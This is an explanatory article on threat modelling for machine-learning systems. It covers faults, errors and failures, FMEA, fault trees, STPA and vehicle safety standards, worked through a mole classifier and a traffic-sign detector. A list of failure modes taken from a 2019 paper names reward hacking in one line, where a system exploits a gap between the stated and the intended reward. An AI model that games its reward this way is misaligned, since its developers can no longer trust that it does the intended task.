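# Threat modelling for machine-learning systems: design faults, technical faults and environmental threats

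## Faults, errors and failures in a machine-learning system

A threat model is a list of the things that can make a system untrustworthy, together with the path from each to its consequences. Engineers use it to remove the worst threats before release and to know what to watch for afterwards. The threats treated here need no attacker, unlike those in computer security, which usually come from a person who wants to steal data or shut a service down. A machine-learning system gets at least part of its behaviour from a model fitted to data. It can go wrong because nobody thought to write a requirement, because a processor is defective, or because the weather differs from the weather in the training pictures.

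"Threat" in this wide sense means anything that can cause a system to stop deserving the trust placed in it. The usage comes from dependability engineering, which studies when people can justifiably trust a computer to do its job. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) uses "threats" as the collective name for faults, errors and failures, and notes that security engineers use the word more narrowly. Its definitions grew out of a terminology committee that began work in 1980, and machine-learning safety researchers still build on them.

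### From fault to failure

Faults, errors and failures form a causal chain. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the established or suspected cause of an error. It stays dormant until an input or condition activates it, and then it produces an error. Many errors never become failures, because a later calculation overwrites the wrong value, no output needs it, or a redundant component supplies the right answer. The chain also repeats from component to component, because one component's failure is an external fault for any component that receives its output.

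Suppose a company builds a program that sorts photographs of moles into those a doctor should look at soon and those that can wait. The company's labelling guide omits a rare, pale form of melanoma, and an annotator who comes across one marks it harmless. The wrong label is a dormant fault in the dataset until training activates it. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the model reproduces the labels more closely. The wrong label therefore shifts the weights slightly towards treating pale melanomas as harmless. With one such label among a hundred thousand, the shift is probably too small to change any answer and cause a failure.

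But every annotator works from the same guide. If all of them mark pale melanomas harmless, the finished model carries a flaw, which is a dormant fault in the program the company releases. According to Avižienis and colleagues, the chain can run through the creation or modification of a system as well as through its operation. Months later, a patient uploads a photograph of a pale melanoma. The input activates the fault, the model computes a risk score that is far too low (the error), and the program displays the advice to wait (the failure). A rule that sends every mole above a certain size to a doctor might have prevented this failure. If nothing prevents it, the program's failure becomes an external fault for the clinic that relies on it, and the clinic's own failure is a late diagnosis. What counts as the fault and what as the failure depends on where analysts draw the boundary of the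 system, so they have to set that boundary first.

Definitions of these terms vary between documents. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) follows an international vocabulary in which an error can be a human action and a fault is the manifestation of an error in software, which partly reverses the 2004 order. *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (2024) keeps that order, with the fault as root cause, and counts semantically incorrect text as a failure of an AI service.

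### Where faults enter

The wrong label entered through the data, but faults can also arise in eight other places. The requirements may omit a case, as the labelling guide did. The training objective, the quantity that training maximises or minimises, may reward something slightly different from what the developers want. The training run, a long computation, can go wrong partway. The resulting model may be too small for the task, or may rely on a pattern that holds only in the training data. Serving software, which passes inputs to the finished model and returns its outputs, can cut an input short or apply a wrong setting. The hardware can return a wrong result without reporting an error. The surroundings include the weather, the street and the services a system depends on, such as the power, cooling, communication links and position signals that Avižienis and colleagues name. Finally, users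 may misread an output or use the system in a way its developers never considered.

The 2024 survey divides the system into six layers: service, model, framework, toolkit, platform and infrastructure. These layers are useful for tracing a crash through a software stack, but none is reserved for requirements or users. An analyst who relied only on them could easily overlook the labelling guide.

### Why learned behaviour has no complete specification

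For conventional software, a tester can often settle a dispute by comparing what the program does with what its specification requires. This is rarely possible for learned behaviour. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, argues that nobody can feasibly specify the correct output for every possible input except in trivial applications, and that training data take the place of a detailed specification. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, point out that people usually use machine learning because a full specification is out of reach and a model can learn from examples instead. Developers choose the model's structure and the training procedure, but according to Khlaaf, those choices determine only how the model learns, not what it will learn.

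*Applying a Requirements-Focused Agile Management Approach for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) describes the model as a learned specification derived from data. By that description, the wrong labels in the mole program are part of the specification. If the same annotators label the test set from the same guide, the test set contains the same mistake, and the model gets a perfect score on the cases where it is most dangerous.

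What developers can write down is a set of constraints. A requirement such as "detect a pedestrian in the road" is too loose to test, and Burton lists what it leaves out: which characteristics make something a pedestrian, from what distance and behind how much cover the system must detect one, and how many misses in a row it can tolerate before it does something unsafe. He puts the refined requirement in the form of a contract between assumptions A and guarantees G. With M(i) for the system's output on input i, the contract reads:

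for every input i: if A(i) holds, then G(i, M(i)) holds.

The assumptions describe the operating conditions and the guarantees describe acceptable output. Since nobody can prove this for every input to a realistic system, Burton replaces it with a probability. Among the inputs that satisfy A, weighted by how often each occurs in use, the share that also satisfies G must reach an acceptance criterion AC:

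P(G | A) ≥ AC.

A system's overall failure rate is hard to estimate because it depends on how often each situation occurs in use, which nobody knows exactly. Suppose a detector misses one pedestrian in a thousand by day and one in five at dusk, and dusk makes up 1% of its use. A test on daytime images gives a failure rate of 0.1%. The true rate is 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.2, or about 0.3%, which is three times as high. Two thirds of the misses happen at dusk, which the test left out.

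*Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) reports that teams building on large language models increasingly treat a reference dataset, a scoring rubric and a set of thresholds as an executable specification, which they keep under version control and rerun throughout the system's life. This gives testers something definite to run, but it is still a sample, and the people who write it can leave things out as easily as they could from a written document. It therefore matters that Avižienis and colleagues define failure against what the system is supposed to do, not against the written description of it, so that a system can meet its specification and still fail. They concede that, under this definition, some failures are open to dispute and people may recognise them only by their consequences.

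### Three classes of threat

Threats that do not involve an attacker fall into three classes. A design fault is a wrong or missing requirement, objective or design decision in a system that was built as designed. A technical fault is hardware or software that does not behave as designed. An environmental threat is an operating condition that differs from what the designers assumed.

In their 2004 taxonomy, Avižienis and colleagues classify faults differently, using eight criteria. These include whether a fault arises during development or use, inside or outside the system, and from human or natural causes. With two options for each criterion, there would be 256 combinations, but they judge only 31 likely. They group these into three overlapping categories: development faults, which arise before the system enters service or during maintenance; physical faults, which affect hardware; and interaction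 faults, which come from outside during use.

| Threat | Class used here | Group in the 2004 taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| A requirement that nobody wrote | Design fault | Development |
| A bug in the serving software | Technical fault | Development |
| A processor with a production defect | Technical fault | Development and physical |
| A memory chip that wears out | Technical fault | Physical |
| A wrong setting entered during a live update | Technical fault | Interaction |
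| Fog that the design ruled out | Environmental threat | Interaction |

The two divisions do not match one to one. Technical faults appear in all three of the older groups, and the development group contains both the missing requirement and the bug, which have to be found in different ways. A tester can find the bug by comparing the program with its design, but that comparison will not reveal the missing requirement, because the program and the design agree.

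Road-vehicle standards make a similar distinction. As Burton explains, functional-safety standards such as ISO 26262 deal with malfunctions, including faults in the hardware and software that run a model. ISO 21448 deals with foreseeable misuse and with systems whose function is insufficient for some situation they meet. Technical faults also differ in how they arise. Khlaaf stresses that hardware parts fail at random, at rates engineers can measure, whereas software failures are systematic and persist, even on a new server, until someone changes the design or the code.

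Which class a threat belongs to depends on what somebody wrote down. Dario and colleagues studied a model that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. Its operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is designed to work, requires a marked runway in full view, an aircraft within a set approach cone, and clear daylight with no fog or rain. If an aircraft with this system flies into fog and the model misses the runway, the cause is an environmental threat, since the condition breaks a written assumption. Now strike the clause about weather and keep everything else, including training images that show only clear days. Fog lies inside the domain, the model ought to cope, and the cause of the same missed runway is a gap in the training data: a design fault. (If the plan had called for foggy images and a script had dropped them, it would be a technical fault.)

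This makes it easy for developers to shift responsibility for a problem by narrowing the domain on paper. The narrower domain protects people only if something keeps the system inside it. In the runway experiment, the researchers built a monitor for that purpose, but it checked only the aircraft's position and attitude because the image collection had no weather information. They also found that only about 64% of the 12,212 training images lay within the approach cone, and removed the rest before training. An analyst should therefore record the assumption about the domain next to the class, and give both classes where the documents don't settle which one applies.

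### Earlier lists of failure modes

An early attempt to put threats with and without an attacker side by side came from Microsoft and Harvard. Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues (2019), in *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, listed eleven intentional failures, such as poisoned training data and stolen models, and six unintentional ones:

- reward hacking, where a system exploits a gap between the stated reward and the intended one;
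- side effects, where a system disrupts its surroundings in pursuit of its goal, like a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase on its way;
- distributional shift, a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it meets in use;
- natural adversarial examples, ordinary inputs that happen to defeat the model;
- common corruptions of an image, such as noise, tilt or fog;
- testing that leaves out realistic conditions.

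"Failure Modes in Machine Learning" defines an unintentional failure as one where the system "produces a formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". That definition covers design faults well and environmental threats fairly well. It excludes technical faults, because their outcomes are not formally correct, so none of the six unintentional failures in the paper's list concerns a defective chip or a bug in serving code. The paper lists software bugs among the intentional failures, as something for an attacker to exploit. The sixth unintentional failure, poor testing, differs from the other five because it lets a fault through but does not itself make an output wrong.

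Later catalogues fill some of the gaps. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) criticises several older lists because they predate large language models and leave out the components now used with them, such as document retrieval and calls to outside tools. *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) derives 23 failure modes from 150 incidents in running services and sorts them by the boundary between components where they occur. That fits the 2004 chain, in which one component's failure is the next one's fault. The increase from six to 23 is weak evidence that systems have become worse, because the Microsoft list drew its examples from the research literature and the newer one started from incidents.

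Microsoft based its threat-modelling guidance on only the intentional half. In *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) match most of the attacks to a familiar security problem. They classify forcing a chosen misclassification, for example, as remote elevation of privilege. One of their review questions applies just as well without an attacker: how would the team know if outputs were wrong but no component reported an error? Analysts using STRIDE, an older security method, ask how an adversary could achieve spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service or elevation of privilege in each part of a system. Without an adversary, analysts have no goal to reason back from, so they start from the system's parts and assumptions, and also consider the harm that the system can do to its surroundings.

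### Reliability and safety

A failure can affect a system's reliability or its safety, which people often confuse. Reliability is how consistently a system delivers correct service over a stated time and under stated conditions. Safety is the absence of unacceptable harm to people, property or the surroundings.

Two hypothetical makes of driverless warehouse truck fail in different ways. The first stops whenever its camera image is unclear, about ten times a shift, and blocks the aisle until a worker resets it. It is unreliable, but nobody gets hurt. The second runs for 10,000 hours on average between failures, but when it fails, it keeps driving at full speed even with a person in front of it. A warehouse manager would rightly call the second truck more reliable, but a hundred such trucks, each working 2,000 hours a year, will together have about twenty of these failures a year.

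Avižienis and colleagues call a system fail-safe when its failures are, to an acceptable extent, all minor, meaning that the harm is about as large as the benefit of normal service. The first truck comes close to that, but it is less available, meaning less ready to work. Avižienis and colleagues note that availability and safety can conflict. Stopping is a minor failure only where standing still is harmless, and an aircraft on its final approach cannot safely stop.

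A system can also do harm while doing what its developers asked. Khlaaf objects to the common practice in AI research of treating a system as safe when it meets its developers' intent, because the intent itself can produce a hazard (a state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions). In her example, an automated car must get into the correct lane before a turn. A car that meets this requirement perfectly may cut in front of a lorry. The safety requirement, stated separately, is that the car must not cross a lane boundary if that would force another road user travelling at legal speed to accelerate, brake or corner at more than two metres per second squared.

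### The threat register

Analysts record all this in a threat register, a table with one row for each threat and columns that follow the chain from cause to consequence. The columns for cause, model insufficiency, triggering condition and countermeasures come from Burton's analysis, and risk assessment adds severity and likelihood. The table below shows the row for the mole program vertically, with one line for each column.

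| Column | Entry for the mole program |
|---|---|
| Threat | The labelling guide omits pale melanoma |
| Class and point of entry | Design fault; requirements, then data |
| Assumption it breaks | The labels cover every form of melanoma the program will meet |
| Trigger | A patient uploads a photograph of a pale melanoma |
| Error | The risk score is far too low |
| Failure, and any signal of it | The program advises the patient to wait; no warning appears |
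| Consequence for reliability | Small on average, since the type is rare; large for these patients |
| Hazard and consequence for safety | A patient with cancer trusts the advice; late treatment, possibly death |
| Safeguards, and what could defeat them together | Size rule; second model, useless if it learned from the same labels |
| Severity and likelihood | Catastrophic; likelihood unknown until someone counts pale melanomas among users |

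Using a second model to catch the first one's mistakes provides limited protection if both learned from the same labels, because they will tend to fail on the same photographs. This is a common-cause failure, in which several parts or safeguards fail from one shared cause. An analyst who multiplies the two models' separate error rates, as if they were independent, will estimate a risk that is far too low.

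The likelihood column is the hardest to fill. Assessors usually combine a hazard's severity and probability into a single risk index, a practice Khlaaf adopts. She also regards the probability of failures in AI-based systems as an open problem, because engineers have measured failure rates for mechanical parts but not for learned behaviour. An engineer may well have a failure rate for a worn chip, but nobody has one for the missing line in the labelling guide, so "unknown", with a note of what would settle it, is a better entry than a guess.

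## Listing the threats to a traffic-sign detector

The example in this section is a car with a camera behind its windscreen. A model finds speed-limit signs in the images and reads the numbers, and the car sets its speed to match until it passes another sign. The driver remains responsible and can override the system at any time. The system has few parts, which makes it convenient for building a threat register from start to finish.

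*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), written for the British Standards Institution (BSI), follows a traffic-sign detector from its safety requirements to its final tests. It applies ISO/PAS 8800 (*Road vehicles*, 2024), a specification for AI in vehicles from the International Organization for Standardization. Hawkins covers only errors caused by insufficiencies of the model, meaning situations it cannot handle well enough. He assumes that others handle random hardware failures and faults in the platform that runs the model. A register for the whole car must also include those failures and faults. Hawkins wrote his requirements for stop signs, so the register for the speed-sign car also needs new ones. All figures for the speed-sign car are invented unless they come from a named source.

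### The system and its operating conditions

Hawkins divides the detector into three functions. Software first adjusts each image's brightness and size and removes noise. It can also reject images that are too dark or come from a damaged camera. The model then draws a box around each sign, and a classifier labels what is in the box. The results go into an object database, which tracks what is near the car, and a decision component acts on them.

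The speed-sign car also has a processor, a cruise controller, a driver and a digital map with the limit for every road. The car uses the map's limit only where the camera has reported no sign. To guard against stray readings, it acts on a sign only after six images agree. The processor handles ten images a second.

The next step is to describe the operational design domain. Hawkins's detector works on British roads, and he describes the conditions there by six features: rain, fog, angle of glare, ambient light, how much of the sign is hidden, and damage to the sign. Each feature has three or four levels, which gives 1,728 combinations. He requires sample images for every viable combination and wants them for all types of sign. With 43 types, there could be up to 74,304 kinds of image, while the collection he describes holds about 52,000 images. Some combinations never occur, and Hawkins fills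 gaps with synthetic rain, fog and glare. Even so, the data is likely to cover many conditions thinly or not at all. His list of features, which he calls simplified, also omits snow.

### The assumptions

Assumptions about distance and time are among the easiest to check. Hawkins requires the detector to find a stop sign in 95% of the images in which one stands within 80 metres of the car. Suppose the team copies the 80 metres into its requirements for speed signs. A car approaching a village at 60 mph covers 27 metres a second. Six images take 0.6 seconds, during which the car travels 16 metres, leaving 64 metres for braking. If it brakes at a comfortable 2 metres per second squared, it passes the 30 mph sign at about 48 mph, even though every part has met its requirement. Hawkins notes that the distance depends on the car's maximum speed and on its braking in bad road conditions, so the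 fault lies in copying his number without redoing his calculation.

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) examines a similar system, which warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a no-entry sign. The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, the pilot takes three seconds to react, and the camera must detect a sign from as far as 85 metres. Together with the braking rate and the detector's speed, these figures limit the system to twelve images for confirming a sign.

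Another assumption in interpreting the 95% figure is that misses are independent. If they were, the chance of missing a sign in twelve consecutive images would be 0.05¹², or about two in ten quadrillion. But all twelve images show the same sign, and a branch that hides it in one image probably hides it in the next. A detector that misses one sign in twenty in all its images, and always detects the others, would also find 95%.

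The training images are another source of threats. Hawkins's come from German roads, and he has the signs that don't exist in Britain removed, but the German images also lack some British signs. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (Gao, Wen and Machida, 2025) uses the best-known public collection of German signs for its experiments. That collection has no 40 limit, although 40 mph is common in Britain. Hawkins requires an equal number of samples for every sign in the British regulations. A team that checked this sign by sign would notice the gap, but one that looked only at the total number of speed signs would not, since he found more of those than he needed and discarded some.

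For the speed-sign car, the written list of assumptions reads:

- the car stays on British roads, where limits are in miles per hour;
- the training images show every British limit;
- 80 metres is enough distance to read a sign and slow down;
- the camera points where the factory aimed it, and every image is new;
- the processor handles ten images a second in all weathers;
- if the camera misses a sign, the map is probably right;
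- the driver watches the road and the speedometer.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts list the ways each part of a system can fail and trace the effects up to the whole system. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) describes it as a long-standing method for improving reliability that starts from a list of the functions each part performs. FMEA is a good way to find the hardware and software rows that Hawkins leaves to others.

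The first threat is a misaligned camera. A garage might replace the windscreen and refit the camera one degree out of line. At 80 metres, this shifts the apparent position of a sign by 1.4 metres, more than the 1.2 metres Hawkins allows. The car may then apply a 30 sign on a slip road to the motorway beside it and brake hard in fast traffic.

The software that collects the camera's images can also fail, for example by delivering the same image repeatedly. The image is sharp and bright, so the pre-processing software does not reject it. If it shows a 60 sign, the detector will keep reporting 60, even in villages where the limit is lower. The map cannot correct this because the camera takes precedence.

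A processor that overheats may slow down to two images a second. At 70 mph, a sign is within 80 metres for about 2.6 seconds, so the car has time to process only five images, and it needs six. At 30 mph, it has time for eleven, so a test drive through town will not expose the fault.

For the classifier, a single entry called "misreads the sign" would be too coarse. Britain has six common speed limits, from 20 to 70 mph, so there are 30 ways to misread one as another, and in half of them the limit read is too high. Gao and colleagues used FMEA to distinguish such errors. The models in their experiments often read a 20 sign as 70, which could make a car accelerate dangerously. They also mistook a school crossing for a cycle crossing, which matters less because both signs tell drivers to take care.

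Analysts can also treat people as parts of the system. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) extends FMEA to failures that originate in data, models, tools, operating environments and organisations. It includes automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. A driver who has watched the car read signs correctly for a year may stop checking the speedometer. Each detector failure is then more likely to cause harm, even though the detector fails no more often.

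### Why one risk score is not enough

After listing the failures, many teams rank them by a score. They rate severity, occurrence and detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the three. A high rating for detection means that people are unlikely to notice the failure in time. Suppose the analysts rate two misreadings as follows:

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
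| Reads 20 as 70 outside a school | 9 | 2 | 5 | 90 |
| Reads 60 as 50 on an open road | 3 | 6 | 5 | 90 |

These two failures have the same score, although one can kill a child and the other only makes the driver slightly late. The ratings are ranks, so a 9 is worse than a 3 but not necessarily three times as bad, and the product of the ratings has no definite meaning. If the analysts relabelled the worst severity levels 20 and 30 instead of 9 and 10, the order of the scores would change even though the order of severity stayed the same. Small disagreements about a rating can also change which failure is fixed first. If someone lowers the detection rating of the school misreading from 5 to 4, its score falls to 72, and a team that works down the list will start with the failure that only delays the driver.

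Gao and colleagues drop the detection rating because their system works in real time, and multiply only probability and severity. With the ratings above, both failures then score 18. Without the detection rating, a failure that sets off a warning also gets the same score as one that does not.

Road-vehicle engineers look up the risk in a table instead. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) explains that ISO 26262 combines the severity of the harm, how often people are exposed to the situation, and how easily they can control it. The result is either a level from A to D, with D the most demanding, or "quality management" (QM) for risks too low to need a level. The table has no arithmetic to misuse, but it still trades severity against frequency. When the driver can hardly control the event, light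 injuries in a common situation and life-threatening injuries in an uncommon one both get level B.

It is safer to keep the ratings in separate columns and sort by severity first. Separate columns also allow an entry of "unknown", which can't be multiplied with the other ratings.

### Fault trees

Fault tree analysis works in the opposite direction. Analysts choose one harmful event, write it at the top, and work downward through its possible causes until they reach events whose probability they can estimate. Two kinds of junction connect the levels. At an "or" junction, any one of the causes is enough, and at an "and" junction, all of them must occur together. For a car that fails to slow down where a lower limit begins, the tree looks like this:

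- The car fails to slow down (any one is enough)
  - It receives no new limit (both are necessary)
    - The camera misses the sign
    - The map is wrong
  - The camera reads a higher number than the sign shows
  - The cruise controller does not act on the correct limit

Suppose the camera misses a sign with probability 0.02 and the map is wrong with probability 0.05. If the two are independent, they coincide with probability

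0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001,

or once in a thousand signs. Now suppose that for 1% of the time, snow disables both. It covers the signs, and it also hides the lane markings and kerbs by which the car finds its position on the map, so the car looks up the limit of the wrong road. The probability becomes

0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.001 ≈ 0.011,

which is eleven times as high. This is a common-cause failure: two safeguards that look separate on the diagram fail together. Snow now accounts for about 91% of the total. If the team spends a year halving the camera's miss rate, the total drops by less than 5%. If it makes the car switch the function off and warn the driver in half of the snow, the total drops by about 45%.

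FMEA can easily miss this threat. An analyst who considers only the camera gives its failure a low severity because the map will supply the limit. The analyst makes the same entry for the map, with the camera as the safeguard. Both entries are correct for a single failure, but neither covers snow. The fault tree would miss the tilted camera that makes the car brake on the motorway, because the tree's top event is a car that fails to slow down, so an analyst needs a separate tree for each kind of harm.

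Engineers also use fault trees to divide up a permitted amount of risk. Pai builds on an earlier analysis of the aircraft system, which classed the loss of the warning as minor. Regulatory guidance allows a minor failure up to once in a thousand flight hours. Within that limit, the earlier analysis assigned 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to missed signs. Assuming two signs and four hours on an average flight, Pai halves that to 2 × 10⁻⁴ and uses the result to calculate how often the model may miss a sign in a single image.

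Whether such numbers make sense for a learned model is in dispute. Khlaaf argues that FMEA and fault trees do not suit AI systems, since engineers developed them for parts that fail at random, and that they are unlikely to uncover faults in the design. Pai also regards a model's mistakes as systematic, because a model that has stopped learning always gives the same answer to the same image. The randomness, on his account, lies in which images the model meets. He defines the probability of failure as

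P(failure) = Σ w(x) P(x),

where the sum runs over all inputs x, P(x) is how often x occurs, and w(x) is 1 if the model gets x wrong and 0 if it gets it right. As with the pedestrian detector at dusk, the camera's 0.02 holds only for a particular mix of roads and weather. Khlaaf's objection therefore still applies to any figure that comes without its operating conditions, and to any team that expects a calculation of probabilities to turn up a missing requirement.

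### System-theoretic process analysis

Some accidents happen even though every part works as designed. Analysts look for these with system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson of MIT developed. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) describes its four steps. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, then turn each hazard into a constraint. For the speed-sign car, one loss is an injury, one hazard is driving too fast for the road, and the constraint is that the car must not exceed the limit. Next, they draw a diagram of which people and components control what. Then they identify the conditions under which each control action would be unsafe. Finally, they look for reasons each unsafe action might occur.

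The control action that matters most here is "set the speed to the new limit". Going through the ways in which it can be unsafe gives the following:

| Problem with the action | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing | The car passes a 30 sign and continues at 60 mph |
| Wrongly given | The car brakes for a 30 sign that applies only to the slip road |
| Mistimed | The car accelerates as soon as it reads a 60 sign, before the 30 limit ends |
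| Too long | The car turns off a 60 road into a housing estate, sees no sign and stays at 60 mph |
| Too short | The object database discards a temporary 50 limit at busy roadworks, and the car returns to the map's 70 |

The last example follows from a remark of Hawkins's that the database has limited room and has to merge or discard objects.

An analyst using FMEA would probably miss the mistimed action, because no part has failed. The camera detects the 60 sign from 80 metres away, as it should, the classifier reads it correctly, and the cruise controller responds as designed. Accelerating at a gentle 1.5 metres per second squared, the car is doing about 45 mph by the time it reaches the sign, with houses on both sides. Nobody wrote a requirement that the car must wait until it has passed the sign before speeding up. A team that adapted Hawkins's requirements line by line would miss this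 too, because the question does not arise for a stop sign.

STPA can miss threats too. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) reports that all the studies it surveyed treat a whole component as the smallest unit, so they do not look inside the model or at how developers trained it. An analyst might write "the model misreads the sign" as the reason for an unsafe action and stop there. An analyst who applies FMEA to the training data, and asks how it could be incomplete, is more likely to find the missing 40 sign. The paper proposes an extension, DeepSTPA, to close this gap.

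STPA also takes a lot of work. Hong and colleagues tried to speed it up with GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, on an app that recommends walking trails. From 20 groups of people with an interest in the app, they arrived at 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, then merged the hazards into 50. Generating the hazards cost less than two dollars, but the experiment does not show how many of the 50 matter or how many are missing. The researchers designed safeguards for only three of the 50.

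### How the vehicle standards fit together

Together, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 cover most of the threats to the speed-sign car. The slow processor and the repeated image fall under ISO 26262 because they deviate from the specified behaviour, in the terms of *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023). ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies, which *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) divides into incomplete requirements and technical limitations. The missing 40 sign and the early acceleration come from incomplete requirements. A camera that cannot read a sign in heavy rain has a technical limitation.

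*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) interprets ISO 21448 to mean that hazardous behaviour occurs when at least one triggering condition activates a functional insufficiency. Until then, the insufficiency has no effect, much like a dormant fault in the 2004 taxonomy.

ISO/PAS 8800 brings the two standards together for AI. As ISO explains in the introduction, the specification handles malfunctions by adapting ISO 26262 and insufficiencies by extending ISO 21448. For the insufficiencies it adds a causal chain that begins inside the development process. UL Solutions' *Safety-Related Systems in Road Vehicles with Artificial Intelligence Are Addressed in ISO/PAS* (2025), a consultancy's account, gives an example in which the training images lack a certain kind of animal. For the 40 sign, the same chain runs as follows:

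1. The root cause is a data specification that does not list every British limit.
2. As a result, the training images contain no 40 sign, and the model has an insufficiency.
3. The triggering condition is a 40 sign beside the road.
4. The model's error is to label it 60, since it has to choose among the limits it knows.
5. The hazardous behaviour is a car that drives at 60 mph in a 40 limit.
6. The harm is a collision, if somebody is in the way.

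In this chain, snow is the triggering condition, and the detector's inability to recognise signs through it is the insufficiency. The register lists snow as an environmental threat if the designers assumed signs would be clear. The two descriptions are compatible, but a team that sees an insufficiency will look for a better detector, while one that sees a broken assumption will try to keep the car out of the snow.

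A team cannot use ISO/PAS 8800 alone to decide which outcomes to prevent, because ISO leaves the analysis of hazards and risks for the whole vehicle to the older standards. ISO already lists the specification as due for revision.

A driver-assistance function can need no special measures against malfunctions under ISO 26262 and still have a hazard that falls under ISO 21448. Abbaspour and colleagues, who work for the chip maker Qualcomm, studied a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. Their ISO 26262 analysis rated unintended activation of this feature QM, the lowest rating, which requires no special measures, because the driver remains responsible for the car. Their ISO 21448 analysis found that the perception software could wrongly judge a road suitable and invite the driver to let go. This hazard could cause severe injuries, though a driver can normally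 control it. The researchers assumed that the remaining risk was too high and did not measure it, so the case only illustrates the problem. The same reasoning applies to the speed-sign car, where the driver is also responsible, so a QM rating does not justify leaving out the rows on insufficiencies.

### The finished register

The table shows eight rows, sorted by class. It combines some of the columns of the full register to save space.

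| Threat, and the assumption it breaks | Class; how an analyst finds it | Path from trigger to failure | Reliability; safety | Safeguard, and what could defeat it | Severity; likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No 40 sign in the training images; the images show every limit | Design fault; FMEA of the data | The car meets a 40 sign and the model labels it 60; no warning | Fails at most 40 signs; speeding near homes | Sign-by-sign check of the data; useless if the checklist is German | Possibly fatal; near certain on British roads |
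| Detection distance copied from stop signs; 80 metres is enough | Design fault; calculation from the assumptions | The limit drops from 60 to 30 and the car passes the sign at 48 mph | Late at every large drop; speeding into villages | Map gives early notice of the limit; fails if the camera overrides it | Possibly fatal; certain at large drops |
| Car accelerates on reading a higher limit; a limit starts at its sign | Design fault; STPA | The car leaves a village and reaches 45 mph before the 30 limit ends | Early at every rise; speeding among pedestrians | Wait until the car has passed the sign; fails if it misjudges the distance | Possibly fatal; certain until someone adds the rule |
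| Camera software repeats one image; every image is new | Technical fault; FMEA | A 60 sign fills the last image and the car stays at 60 mph; no warning | All later readings wrong; speeding for miles | Check the time stamp on each image; fails if the software stamps copies as new | Possibly fatal; unknown until tests on the real hardware |
| Processor overheats; ten images a second in all weathers | Technical fault; FMEA | On a hot day the car gets five images at 70 mph, needs six and ignores the sign | Misses signs only on fast roads; harm if the map is also wrong | Temperature alarm and map; an old map defeats the second | Serious; measurable in a heat chamber |
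| Camera one degree off; it points where the factory aimed it | Technical fault; FMEA | The car assigns a slip-road sign to the motorway and brakes | Repeated false braking; collision from behind | Realignment after repairs; fails if the garage skips it | Serious; unknown until someone counts faulty repairs |
| Snow covers signs and markings; the map is right if the camera misses a sign | Environmental threat; fault tree | Camera and map fail together and the car keeps its old speed | No service in snow; speeding on a slippery road | Switch off when markings disappear; fails if the car takes tyre tracks for markings | Possibly fatal; about 1% of the time |
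| Driver takes the car to France; limits are in miles per hour | Environmental threat; review of the assumptions | The car reads 50 km/h as 50 mph and drives at 80 km/h | Wrong at every sign; speeding in towns | Satellite position selects the unit; fails if it is missing at start-up | Possibly fatal; unknown until someone counts trips abroad |

Who has to act on a threat depends on its class. A better processor will not remove any of the three design faults, and the camera can be misaligned after a repair even if the requirements are perfect. Some safeguards also conflict. The map can correct the copied distance only if it may override the camera, but an outdated map that can do so could make the car brake or speed up for no reason. The team can test several rows by fault injection, such as by repeatedly feeding a test car the same image.

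The team can safely enter "near certain" in the likelihood column for the 40 sign, because the car will encounter one within hours. To estimate the likelihood of the trip to France, the manufacturer could use ferry statistics or data from earlier models. Until somebody does, the team has to decide about that row on severity alone.

### What the EU AI Act requires providers to foresee

For some AI systems, this kind of analysis is becoming a legal duty. Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks throughout a system's life. They must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when the system is used for its intended purpose. They must also evaluate the risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse and any risks revealed by monitoring after the sale, then take measures against these risks. Article 9 covers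 only risks that providers can reasonably reduce through development, design or adequate technical information.

Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to "errors, faults or inconsistencies" within the system or its environment, including those that arise from contact with people and other systems. The solutions it mentions include backup and fail-safe plans. Together, the two articles cover all three classes in the register. The repeated image and the snow fall under Article 15, while the missing 40 sign and the trip to France fall under Article 9 as risks a provider could reasonably foresee. Neither article prescribes FMEA, fault trees or STPA.

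*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, changed the dates from which the duties for high-risk systems apply. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU product-safety law, such as medical devices.

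Neither date applies directly to the maker of the speed-sign car, even if it sells the car in the EU. Article 2 of the Act exempts vehicles under EU type-approval law from most of its provisions, including Articles 9 and 15. Instead, the European Commission has to take those requirements into account when it writes new type-approval rules for AI safety components, and the manufacturer will have to follow those rules.

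## Missing requirements in three robotaxi cases

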